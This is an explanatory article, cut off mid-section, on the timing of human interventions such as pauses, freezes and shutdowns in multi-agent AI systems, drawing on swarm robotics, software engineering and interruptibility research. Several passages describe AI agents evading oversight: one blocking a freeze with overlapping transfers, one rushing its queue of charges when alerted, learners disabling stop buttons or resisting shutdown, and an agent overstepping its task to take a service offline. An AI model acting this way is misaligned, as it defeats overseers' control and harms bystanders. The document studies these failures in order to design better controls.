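# When to intervene in an AI system whose parts act on the same things

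## What it means to intervene in a system with several acting parts

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One agent may split a job and hand the pieces to others, and these agents often change the same files, accounts or machines. An intervention is any human act that changes such a system while it runs, from refusing a single action to shutting everything down. Intervening late lets a fault continue to do damage, but intervening at once may interrupt other agents halfway through work that somebody depends on. No single research field studies the choice of when to intervene under one name, so knowledge about it comes from engineering, machine learning, human factors, accident investigation and law.

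### A ledger with four agents

A bank runs four agents on one ledger, its record of who holds how much money. When a tenant sends rent to a landlord, a debit agent takes the sum from the tenant's account and a credit agent then adds it to the landlord's. A notice agent emails the tenant that the rent has arrived and marks the transfer as notified. A fee agent posts monthly charges to accounts across the bank. The employee who oversees the system gets an alert that the fee agent may be charging some customers twice. She can freeze the whole ledger, so that nothing posts to it, or stop only the fee agent.

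Suppose the alert comes just after the debit and just before the credit. A freeze ends the double charges but leaves the rent in neither account, and because email does not pass through the ledger, the notice agent may still write that the landlord has the money. If she stops only the fee agent, the rent arrives, but charges already in the ledger's queue may still post. If the fault lies somewhere else, the overcharging continues while she believes she has ended it. She could also wait for the credit and then freeze, but wrong charges could go through in the meantime. The alert indicated only a possible fault, and if the fee agent was right all along, the freeze delays somebody's rent unnecessarily.

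Each of the four agents is a component, a part of the system that chooses and carries out its own actions. A component need not contain a language model; it can be an automated service or a brake controller. The ledger is the agents' shared action space, the set of things that two or more components can change. When the overseer stops the fee agent, the other three are co-acting components because they are acting on the same things at that moment.

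The tenant, the landlord and the overcharged customers are bystanders, meaning people or systems outside the AI system that can be harmed by its actions or by stopping them. The bank is not a bystander, since it delegated the work. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish affected people from those who delegate because affected people may have neither delegated the work nor operated the system, and so need their own ways to be notified, complain and obtain a remedy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a real case in which an Amazon coding agent with orders to fix a bug took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent.

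Delay harm is the harm done between the start of the trouble and the moment the intervention takes effect. In the ledger case, it is the double charges that post in that time. Interruption harm is the harm that the intervention itself does to co-acting components, unfinished work and bystanders, here the stranded rent and the false email. The two harms fall on different people, so the overseer has to weigh harm to some people against harm to others. Delay harm usually grows the longer she waits, but interruption harm from a freeze can be zero just before the debit, large a moment later, and zero again once the credit posts.

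### From onset to settled state

| Stage | In the ledger case |
|---|---|
| Onset | The fee agent posts its first wrong charge |
| Detection | A monitor or a customer's complaint produces the alert |
| Decision | The overseer chooses what to do |
| Command | She sends the instruction to stop or freeze |
| Last effect | The last wrong charge posts |
| Settled state | The accounts agree again, the rent has arrived, and the tenant has a correct notice |

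The time it takes to stop a system depends on which two stages you measure between. From the command to the last effect, it might be a fraction of a second. From onset, it might be a month if nobody looks at the charges until a customer reads a statement. Measuring to the settled state adds the time needed for refunds. A faster switch shortens only the time between the command and the last effect, so it does little for a bank whose main delay is in noticing the problem.

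An acknowledgement of the command is not the last effect either. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, a system for containing faults that spread between agents, treat the alert, the decision, the confirmation that a control is in force and the effects themselves as separate events. Their planner counts a control as useful against a pending action only if

$$t + \beta + L < d$$

where $t$ is the present time, $\beta$ an allowance for planning, $L$ the time that the command should need to take hold where the action happens, and $d$ the earliest moment at which the action could take effect. By default they set $\beta$ at 50 milliseconds and $L$ at 400. On those settings a charge due to post in 0.3 seconds is out of reach and one due in two seconds is not. $L$ is an estimate, and a queue can make the command slower than that, which is why the system also waits for confirmation.

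The fault can also spread while the overseer is still learning about it. If a wrong fee lowers a customer's balance, the debit agent may read the lower balance and reject a valid payment. Stopping the fee agent after that doesn't reverse the rejection. Zhan and colleagues designed their approach to address this problem: stopping only the source misses the agents that have already read its output, while stopping the whole workflow also halts healthy work.

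### What the command acts on

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that many call a harness. The harness sends the model the task, a record of events so far and a list of tools, such as a function that posts a debit or one that sends an email. The model's output may contain a request to use a tool. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Zhu and Cai write the full system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, for model, harness, environment and the user or institution that delegates authority, because a change to any of these can change how the agent behaves.

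*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that people can halt the program that executes a model's requests, whatever text the model produces. A model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the account executes it. People can therefore stop the email by revoking a credential or cutting a connection.

Halting an agent between two turns of the loop is simpler than halting it during a tool call, which in some agent frameworks runs to its end once it has begun. The model's only memory of the task is its record. If the harness pauses the credit agent and later restarts it with the old record, nothing in the model's input shows that time has passed or that other agents have changed the ledger. Each agent usually has its own record, so a freeze appears in the notice agent's record only if a message or tool result puts it there.

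### Commit points and safe stopping points

A commit point is the moment after which a component can no longer withdraw an action by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places it where a tool call crosses the system's boundary and becomes visible outside or hard to compensate for. An action can be blocked locally until that point, but afterward somebody has to repair the result. The debit agent passes its commit point when the ledger accepts the debit, and the notice agent passes its commit point when the mail server takes the message. A stop prevents only actions that have yet to happen, so ending the process that posted a charge leaves the charge in the ledger.

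A safe stopping point is a state in which people can stop a component without leaving shared work inconsistent. The rent transfer has such states before the debit commits and after the credit commits, but not in between. During that gap, the overseer can stop the debit agent harmlessly because it has finished its part, but she should leave the credit agent running, even though it has committed nothing and may look idle. Finding a safe stopping point therefore requires looking at more than one component.

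A well-built ledger posts both halves of a transfer as one transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. This works within one database, but it doesn't cover the email, or the landlord's account if that is at another bank. Agents that work through several outside services may have no common transaction to rely on.

Freezing the whole ledger also requires every transfer to be at a safe stopping point at the same moment, which may never happen by itself on a busy ledger. The bank can make it happen by refusing new transfers and letting those under way finish, but the fee agent may keep charging people in the meantime.

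Engineers met the same problem in older machines. Perez describes process plants in which the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators shut such a plant down in a set order. A machinery standard likewise distinguishes cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power. On a railway, halting one train affects the trains around it. The EU AI Act similarly requires that high-risk AI systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but it does not define what a safe state would be for something like the ledger.

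### Kinds of intervention

Interventions range roughly from light to heavy, according to how much control the overseer takes. Lighter interventions aren't always less harmful. For example, refusing one credit at the wrong moment can do more harm than shutting down a fee agent that has nothing to do.

The lightest intervention is approval before an action, where the component proposes the action and a person responds. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists six possible responses, all given before the action takes effect: allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause and deny. Other components keep working while the reviewer reads, so the balance the proposal was based on may have changed by the time she agrees. If she refuses a credit whose debit has already posted, the tenant's money will have left one account without reaching the other.

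A pause suspends a component and keeps its state so that it can continue later. That state goes out of date as the rest of the system keeps running. Suppose a clerk credits the landlord by hand while the credit agent is paused. When the agent resumes, it may pay the landlord a second time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for safe resumption procedures alongside the power to interrupt, for cases where the interruption proves unnecessary.

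Redirection changes what a component does without ending its work. The overseer might take away the fee agent's permission to post charges but let it keep calculating them, or correct the amount in a proposed charge before the charge is committed. Charges the agent issued before the change remain, and so does any work other agents have based on them.

Cancellation ends one task and leaves the component available for others. It can leave a half-written record, and it can fail to stop work the component has handed on. If the fee agent has asked a separate service to collect a charge, cancelling the fee agent's task may not stop that service. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes that overseers track every sub-process an agent has started or delegated.

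Shutdown completely stops the component or the whole system. Perez observes that jobs the system had scheduled and instructions it had sent remain active afterward, and somebody has to close them one by one before the shutdown is complete. Shutdown may also destroy the only record of the component's unfinished work and leave other components waiting for its reply.

Reversal tries to undo what has already happened. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* leaves it off the scale of responses to a proposed action, because undoing an effect is not a stronger way of refusing it. An agent's own state is easy to reverse, since software can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of that state. But as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out, this does not generally restore payment systems, mailboxes or databases outside the agent. Those need compensation, such as a refund for a wrong charge. The five-plane architecture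 borrows a method from database engineering called the saga, which breaks long work into steps and pairs each step with another that reverses it. Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. Even a refund becomes complicated when other agents may have acted on the wrong balance in the meantime. The architecture proposes to detect such conflicts but does not specify how to coordinate the repair.

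The overseer decides how much of the system to stop separately from how forcefully to stop it. The overseer can act on one task, one component, everything that has used that component's output, or the shared action space. A freeze acts on the shared action space, so the agents keep running and may keep retrying even though the ledger accepts nothing. Airlock's stricter mode has an intermediate scope. It holds the affected work and its possible exits until the controls are confirmed, then releases the holds it does not need.

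### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions. For example, it can show when a freeze costs least if wrong charges arrive at a steady rate, but the bank's records are needed to check whether they do. Proofs about software depend on similar assumptions. Zhan and colleagues assume that every registered message and action passes through software they control, so their guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can bypass that software.

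Tests of agent software measure what a pause or a cancellation stops and what keeps running. We may learn little from them about detection. In their main comparisons, Zhan and colleagues triggered the alert after fixed delays, and it correctly named the source of the fault. The bank's overseer gets no such alert. Experiments with language-model agents also measure how the model behaves, but only in one particular combination of model, harness and task. Perez warns that experiments on resistance to shutdown use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody has data on how often resistance occurs in ordinary use. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

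Studies of human supervisors are mostly relevant to the period between detection and command, when attention and workload matter. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervision dealt with trained operators of fixed-function automation, whereas people now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. Because of this difference, applying the earlier results to agents requires justification.

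Incident investigations can trace real events involving real bystanders, from onset to settled state. One investigation can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not what an earlier or later stop would have done. Large collections of incidents do not fully solve this problem. Wang and colleagues gathered 695 incidents from two public repositories and kept only those in which an agent caused an actual failure or harm, which excludes cases where an early stop prevented both. Such records also vary in how fully they describe the exchanges between the person and the agent, which could help show what the person could still have stopped.

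Rules and technical documents show what a government requires or a developer promises. Zhu and Cai treat a product's availability as evidence that its makers deployed an interface, not that the interface is reliable. Similarly, a documented stop button shows that the overseer can send a command, but not how long charges continue to post afterwards.

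## Mathematical models of when to intervene

A small cost model makes the overseer's choice easier to reason about. The one below is an illustration built for the ledger case, with invented numbers, and does not come from the research literature:

$$C(t) = p\,H(t) + K(t)$$

$t$ is the number of seconds she waits after the alarm before freezing the ledger, and $p$ is the chance that the alarm is true. $H(t)$ is the delay harm from a real fault during the wait, $K(t)$ is the interruption harm from freezing after $t$ seconds, and $C(t)$ is the total harm she should expect. Only $H$ is multiplied by $p$, because nobody is overcharged during the wait if the alarm is false, but a freeze holds up the rent either way. The model leaves out wrong charges posted before the alarm because she can no longer prevent them.

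### Waiting for the credit to post

Suppose the alarm is as likely to be true as false, so $p = 0.5$, and a faulty fee agent overcharges customers by a total of $50 a second. A freeze before second 4 leaves the rent debited from one account but not credited to the other, which does $400 of harm. Once the credit posts at second 4, a freeze does only $20 of harm. Freezing at once therefore costs $400, while waiting until second 4 has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 50 \times 4 + 20$, or $120, so she should wait.

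If the fault does $300 of harm a second, the same wait costs $620 and she should freeze at once. Waiting and freezing at once cost the same at $190 a second. In general, waiting for a known drop in interruption harm is better than intervening at once if the expected harm from the delay is smaller than the drop, which is $380 here.

Freezing partway through the wait is worse than either freezing immediately or waiting for the credit. At $50 a second, a freeze at second 3 costs $475, because the overseer has let the charges run and still strands the rent.

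On a busy ledger the interruption harm may fall gradually, for instance if the bank refuses new transfers and hundreds of open ones finish one after another. She should then keep waiting as long as $K$ falls faster than expected delay harm rises. If there is a best moment partway through, it satisfies

$$p\,H'(t) = -K'(t)$$

where the dashes mean rates of change. Say $K$ starts at $400 and halves every two seconds. At $50 a second the best wait is about 4.9 seconds, and at $200 a second it is about 0.9. At $300 a second she should freeze immediately, since expected delay harm rises by $150 a second while interruption harm falls by at most $139. The equation can also pick out the worst moment instead of the best, so she has to compare its answer with the cost of freezing at once. It is no help with a sudden drop like the one at second 4, where the only sensible candidates are freezing now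 and freezing just after the drop.

She may not know when the credit will post. Suppose it posts at second 2 nine times in ten, but one time in ten the credit agent is stuck and needs until second 22. The average is still four seconds, and at $50 a second, always waiting still costs $120 on average. She can do better by setting a time limit. If the credit has not posted by second 2, another 20 seconds of waiting would cost an expected $500, more than the $400 for stranding the rent, so she freezes then. This lowers the average cost to $108. The saving is small, but without a limit a single stuck agent could keep her waiting indefinitely.

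### Stopping only the suspected agent

The overseer can also stop the fee agent alone, which leaves the rent transfer untouched. Let $q$ be the chance that the fee agent is the source of the trouble if the alarm is true. If it is not, the overcharging continues for $D$ seconds, until she notices her mistake and freezes the ledger after all. With $k$ for the interruption harm of stopping the one agent, the expected cost is

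$$S = k + p\,(1-q)\,[H(D) + K(D)]$$

Suppose $k$ is $10 and the later freeze, at a safe moment, costs $20. The table shows how sure she must be of the culprit before the narrow stop is better than the best freeze.

| | Overcharging of $50 a second | Overcharging of $300 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Best freeze | $120, at second 4 | $400, at once |
| $q$ needed if she sees a mistake after 10 seconds | 0.58 | 0.74 |
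| $q$ needed if she sees a mistake after 60 seconds | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Quick feedback makes up for a poor diagnosis. If the bank can tell within ten seconds whether the charges have stopped, its guess about which agent is at fault only has to be slightly better than a coin flip at the lower rate. If it takes a minute, the bank needs to be nearly certain, because it believes for that whole minute that the trouble is over. A bank might gain more from a monitor that confirms a stop has worked than from a better way to detect the agent at fault.

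The formula assumes that the agents' faults are separate. If the debit agent has already acted on balances that the fee agent got wrong, there may be no single right agent to stop. In that case $q$ is close to zero, even if she has correctly identified where the trouble began.

### Neglect benevolence in robot swarms

In robotics, researchers can sometimes calculate something like $K$ instead of guessing it, because the machines follow known equations of motion. A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate without a central controller, each following local rules for reacting to its neighbours. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the operator's need to let the swarm settle before giving another command.

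The term "neglect benevolence" plays on the older idea of neglect tolerance, how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops. As Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) explain in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, research on independent robots assumes that a neglected robot gets worse with time, so the operator should get back to it soon. But a swarm that is still settling may improve while the operator leaves it alone.

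In their simulated swarm, the operator sends 40 robots a direction in which to travel, but each robot's estimate of its own orientation is wrong, often by tens of degrees, so it turns to a wrong heading. Every two seconds, each robot replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. After enough rounds, all the robots connected through neighbours move the same way. One round is enough if every robot can sense every other, but a sparsely connected swarm needs more. When the operator sends a new direction, the individual errors return and the averaging has to start again.

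Commands can also interfere with each other. A different command makes the robots keep a set distance from their neighbours, which stops the swarm from breaking up. But the robots work out their neighbours' headings by watching them move. If the spacing command comes straight after a change of direction, much of the movement they see is robots adjusting their distance, which adds noise to the averaging. The command can then disrupt a correction already under way, though it would be harmless a few seconds later. Walker and colleagues therefore let the operator decide when to apply the spacing.

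Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition and proved that the effect exists for a class of linear dynamical systems. These are systems whose rate of change is a linear function of their present state. What matters in this account is convergence time, the time the swarm takes to reach its goal. One way to write it is

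$$T(t) = t + \tau(x(t))$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the swarm after it has followed the old command for another $t$ seconds, and $\tau$ is the time it needs to reach the new goal from there. Neglect benevolence is present if $T(t)$ is smaller than $T(0)$ for some wait $t$, and the best moment for the command is the one that makes $T$ smallest. This is the earlier cost model with the alarm certain, delay harm measured in seconds, and the remaining convergence time in place of $K$.

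A made-up case with two robots on a line shows how waiting can help. The robots are heading for a point 2 metres away when the operator decides that they should stop at 1 metre instead, with the gap between them changed by 10 centimetres. The centre of the pair moves at a speed proportional to its remaining distance, so it moves at 2 metres per second with 2 metres to go and at 1 metre per second with 1 metre to go. The gap approaches its target in the same way. The robots have arrived when both the centre and the gap are within 1 centimetre of their targets.

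| When the operator gives the new command | Total time to reach the new goal |
|---|---|
| At once | 4.6 seconds |
| After 0.6 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| After 1 second | 4.3 seconds |
| After 2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

Giving a new command immediately slows the pair down, because the new target is closer. Under the old command, the pair covers most of the first metre at high speed, and the operator can redirect it just before it gets there. She can't wait for the centre to be exactly right, because the gap between the robots doesn't begin to change until she gives the new command. If she waits longer than about 1.1 seconds, the robots overshoot so far that commanding them immediately would have been better.

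The 2014 algorithm finds the best time to give a command by computing the convergence time for commands given at different times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey by Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), calls the algorithm complex for this reason. The calculation requires the swarm's current state, its equations and the new goal. Nagavalli and colleagues argue that people have a limited ability to estimate the best time and that software could calculate it for them, although *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people learned to come close to it. When the full calculation is impractical, Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating how settled the swarm is from the time since the last command, how well the swarm keeps to its direction and how closely it holds together.

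*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) applied its analysis to swarms that change formation. Thome (2014), in a student poster with the same title, showed the principle on small wheeled robots that went from a square to a line. The poster reports a successful demonstration, which shows that the method can run on real robots, but it gives no times, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves. Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara (2017), in *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals*, extended the approach to several goals in a row, where the software chooses the order of the goals and how long each behaviour should run.

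These results don't support a general rule of waiting. If the new goal in the two-robot case were 1 metre behind the pair instead of ahead of it, any delay would take the robots further away, and the best time to send the command would be immediately. The proof also depends on the swarm's equations being linear, which doesn't hold for a ledger, where a rent payment moves to the landlord's account in a single step. Convergence time also ignores any damage done on the way, so a swarm that reached its goal two seconds sooner by passing through a crowd would count as an improvement. The more modest point that a command's effect depends on the system's state when it arrives does carry over to agents.

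### Quiescence: making a safe stopping point

Software engineers have worked out how to create a good moment to intervene, whereas swarm operators wait for one. The engineers needed to replace part of a distributed system (a program spread over several computers) while the rest kept running. Kramer and Magee (1988), in *A model for change management*, aimed for changes that leave the system in a consistent state and disturb the running application as little as possible.

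*The evolving philosophers problem* (1990) developed the method further. The title refers to a standard puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table and share forks with their neighbours. In the evolving version, philosophers join and leave during the meal, and one who walks off at the wrong moment can leave a neighbour waiting forever for a fork.

They consider a component safe to remove only when it is quiescent, a condition that builds on a weaker one called passive. A component is passive when it has finished every transaction it started and will not start another, though it still answers requests from others. It is quiescent when it is also not serving any request and no other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it.

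A component can become passive by itself, but whether it becomes quiescent also depends on what the other components do. Suppose the overseer wants to stop the credit agent, and the debit agent asks the credit agent to pay the landlord after each debit. The debit agent has to become passive first. If a separate scheduling service tells the debit agent when rent is due, and counts the job as finished only when the landlord has been paid, that service must also stop starting jobs. The overseer has to trace the requests back to where the work begins.

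The passive components have to keep answering requests in the meantime. If the credit agent stopped answering, the debit agent could never finish the transfers it had already begun, and the system would be stuck in the state the overseer wanted to avoid. Quiescence therefore has to wait for the slowest open transfer. If three transfers need one, two and four more seconds, the system reaches quiescence after four seconds, even though most of the ledger is ready earlier. This could explain the drop in interruption harm at second 4 in the cost model.

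The rules are based on which components can make requests of which others. Kramer and Magee wanted general rules that someone could apply without knowing what the application was doing at the time. This is attractive for an overseer who can't read four agents' records in four seconds, but it also makes the method cautious. A component has to become passive if it could send a request, even if it wasn't going to. In a system where every agent can call every other, stopping one agent therefore means making them all passive.

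Two assumptions fit today's agents less well. The first is that transactions finish within a limited time, but a language-model agent may work on one task for hours or wait for a person's reply. The second is that components become passive when asked. That is reasonable for planned maintenance of a healthy system, but the fee agent may itself be faulty, and an agent that can't post charges correctly may also be unable to finish its work cleanly. The overseer may then need to make the healthy agents quiescent and cut off the faulty one by force.

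### Tranquility, a weaker condition

*Tranquility* (Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues, 2007) proposes a condition that disturbs less of the system than quiescence, which requires every transaction that might involve a component to finish before anyone replaces it. Under tranquility, a component can be replaced during another component's transaction if it is not in the middle of its own work or of answering a request. It must also either not have taken part in that transaction yet or have already done everything it will be asked to do in it.

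The notice agent, for example, emails the tenant once the rent has arrived. Under quiescence, the bank must hold back new transfers and let all the open ones finish before it replaces the agent. Under tranquility, it can replace the agent without interrupting transfers, even while one is still waiting for its credit, because the agent has not yet taken part in that transfer and the new version can send the email.

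This works because a new version takes over. If the overseer stops the notice agent without replacing it, the transfer will run until it needs a notice and then stall. Tranquility is therefore better suited to replacing a faulty component than to switching one off.

The right moment may also never come, because a busy component may always be partway through its contribution to some transaction. When it does come, it can pass before anyone acts, so the software has to hold incoming requests while it makes the change. If no such moment arrives, the fallback is to bring about quiescence, which disrupts the system for longer.

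Dependencies that run through a third component are a further weakness. Suppose a limit checker gives the debit agent an approval code for each payment, and the credit agent later asks the limit checker to confirm the code. The limit checker appears to have finished with the transaction once it has sent the code. If the bank then replaces it with a version that doesn't recognise old codes, the credit will fail and the rent will be stranded. The debit agent could not have known that the credit agent would go back to the limit checker. Quiescence avoids this if the bank's map of who calls whom is complete, but it requires stopping more of the system.

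### The latest safe moment

Both conditions give the earliest time at which a clean stop is possible. Physical systems often also have a last moment when a stop can still prevent the harm. Engineers who work on runtime assurance, in which simple, trusted software supervises complex software, design around that moment.

A common design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time because it performs better, but nobody has proved that it is safe. A simple backup controller performs worse, but engineers have shown that it can bring the machine to safety from a known set of states. A monitor checks whether the machine is still in one of those states and switches to the backup before the machine can leave them. This check does not require detecting whether the complex controller is faulty.

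For a truck driving straight at an obstacle, the latest moment for the switch is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{g - v^2/2a}{v} - L$$

where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the speed, $a$ the rate at which the brakes slow the truck, and $L$ the time the switch takes. Consider a warehouse truck moving at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 4 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 20 metres away and switching takes half a second, the monitor can leave the complex controller in charge for another 3.5 seconds. A monitor that checks only at intervals has to switch at the last check before that.

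Now suppose the obstacle is a second truck approaching at the same speed. Even if both trucks brake at the same time, they need 8 metres between them, and the gap closes twice as fast. The latest safe moment to intervene is therefore 1 second in, instead of 3.5. If the second truck has no backup controller and keeps coming, stopping the first truck doesn't prevent the collision, and the first truck's backup controller has to make another manoeuvre, such as turning into a side aisle.

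A truck following close behind also shortens the time the backup has before it must brake. If hard braking would cause a rear-end collision, the backup may have to brake at half strength, so it needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4. The deadline for a stationary obstacle is then 2.5 seconds. If engineers test a backup controller on one truck in an empty warehouse, the same controller on the same truck may start braking too late in a full one.

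In the cost model, $H$ now stays near zero until the deadline and then jumps, so waiting until then does little harm and can give another component time to finish. Suppose the first truck is carrying a long load together with a helper, and the two need two seconds to set it down. They have enough time if the obstacle is stationary, but not if it is an oncoming truck. When the latest safe moment comes before the earliest safe stopping point, every option does some damage, and the overseer can only choose the least bad.

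Ledger repairs also have a deadline. The bank can correct an entry in its own books, but once it has sent the day's payments to other banks, it has to ask for the money back. If wrong fees have led to wrong balances, the last chance for an easy repair is before those payments go out, and a debit agent that sends them early leaves less time for it. Zhan and colleagues apply a similar deadline to a single action in Airlock, where a control is only worth trying if it can take effect before the pending action does. Most software agents lack the other half of the Simplex design, a backup with a proof that it can recover. For the ledger, the backup might be a short program that posts no fees and completes open transfers by fixed rules, but somebody has to write and check it before the alarm goes off.

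### Problems with using the models

The interruption harm $K$ is rarely known. A bank could estimate it by multiplying the number of open transfers by the usual cost of a stranded one, but that estimate could be far too low if one of them is a house deposit due within the hour. The overseer doesn't need an exact figure, though. At $50 a second, waiting for the credit costs $120, so waiting is better whenever an immediate freeze would do more than $120 of harm. Her estimate of $400 could be three times too high without changing the decision. At $300 a second the threshold is $620. If she thinks the harm is between $300 and $900, the model can't settle the choice, because the threshold falls within that range.

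The chance that the alarm is true also changes while she waits, but the basic model treats it as fixed. Suppose a one-second check of the ledger would settle whether customers are being charged twice. At $300 a second, under the basic model she should freeze at once, at a cost of $400. If she runs the check first and the alarm is false, she doesn't freeze and loses nothing. If it is true, she freezes a second late and the total is $700, including the $300 customers lose during the check. The expected cost is $350, which is less than the $400 for freezing at once, so the check is worth the delay. At $50 a second, she would have waited four seconds anyway, and the check saves her only $10.

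This argument works only if the check produces information. If the first alert came from a customer and the bank's monitor can't detect double charges, an overseer who waits for another alert lets the harm continue without learning anything. The absence of another alert lowers $p$ only if a real fault would probably have caused one by then.

The most serious problem is that $H$ and $K$ may depend on how the overseer is expected to act. The models assume that having a policy for intervening does not itself change what happens to the ledger. An agent may act differently if its input includes the alert or the bank's rules for handling it. Training can produce a similar effect if interruptions change which actions earn the agent reward.

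If the bank freezes the ledger only when no transfer is open, an agent that starts a new four-second transfer every three seconds prevents the freeze indefinitely, because one is always open. After 16 seconds, at $50 a second, the expected harm from delay has reached the $400 that an immediate freeze would have cost. A time limit on the wait caps this loss, but it is better for the ledger to refuse new transfers, so that the last one ends within four seconds whatever the agent does.

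Freezing at the first alarm can go wrong in the opposite way. If the fee agent responds to an alarm by posting its whole queue of charges before the freeze takes effect, most of the harm from delay happens immediately. Even an instant freeze then prevents almost none of that harm, and it still holds up the rent payment. The bank could avoid this by holding charges in a queue that the agent can't empty by itself, or by keeping the alarm out of the agent's input. Either measure has to be in place beforehand, because the agent may already have acted while the overseer is working out how long to wait.

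## Learning agents that are interrupted while others keep acting

An agent can adapt to the way people intervene even if its input contains no mention of an alarm or a stopping rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward in the long run. If people keep interrupting it in one kind of situation, it collects less reward there and may learn to avoid that situation.

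*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can change what an agent learns. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The same process could teach an agent to disable its stop button.

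### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. Their interruption scheme has three parts, written $\langle I, \theta, \pi^{INT} \rangle$. The initiation function $I$ gives the chance that an interruption should begin, for example because somebody has pressed a button. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ is the behaviour that then takes over, such as halting or backing away from a cliff. The last part, $\theta_t$, is the probability that the agent really does switch to that behaviour at step $t$ when $I$ calls for it. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the chance that it takes action $a$ is

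$$\theta_t I\,\pi^{INT}(a) + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi(a)$$

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside.

$\theta$ has to start below 1 because a learner must keep trying every action in every situation to learn what each is worth, and it couldn't do that in a situation where the stop always worked. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, a stop still fails in about 7% of the steps where someone calls for it, even after a million steps of training. If the bank tried to freeze four such agents at that point, at least one would keep acting in about 26% of steps. A smaller $c'$ makes these failures rarer but slows exploration.

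Developers can avoid this problem if they finish training before anyone uses the button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent that trained in a simple grid world without interruptions. When a person then pressed the button 50 times, the agent's total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655, but the agent never disabled the button because it had never learned that the button could reduce its reward. Safe interruptibility is for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

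Whether an agent has the property depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The formula assumes that the agent will choose its best action next, even if an interruption prevents that. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next, so the effect of the interruption enters the table.

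Orseau and Armstrong use a choice between two routes to show how interruptions affect Sarsa and Q-learning differently. The first route gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and is never interrupted. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step, but an interruption can force the agent to take a step with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first route is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa comes to rank the first route higher. Q-learning still ranks the second higher and is safely interruptible. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

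### Two cars on a narrow road

An agent in a group can also learn from interruptions of the other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars that earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam is in the first car and Bob is in the second, on a road too narrow for Bob's car to pass.

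Adam often takes over his car to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since avoiding the delays outweighs the small penalty for doing so. When Adam later needs to brake because of snow, he can't do so safely.

Adam's car still obeys him, so testing that car alone would reveal no problem. But his earlier interruptions have taught Bob's car to behave in a way that makes the next interruption more dangerous. In the cost model, Adam's frequent braking has raised the interruption harm of braking. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent doesn't solve this, because Bob's car can't distinguish Adam's interventions from ordinary traffic. A malicious passenger could also use interruptions to teach the car behind them to drive dangerously.

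### Dynamic safe interruptibility

The single-agent definition compares what an agent learns with the best possible policy. In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and they are learning too. Many algorithms have no guarantee of ever settling on a best policy in that setting. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define a property of each learning step, called dynamic safe interruptibility. It has two conditions, which must hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy:

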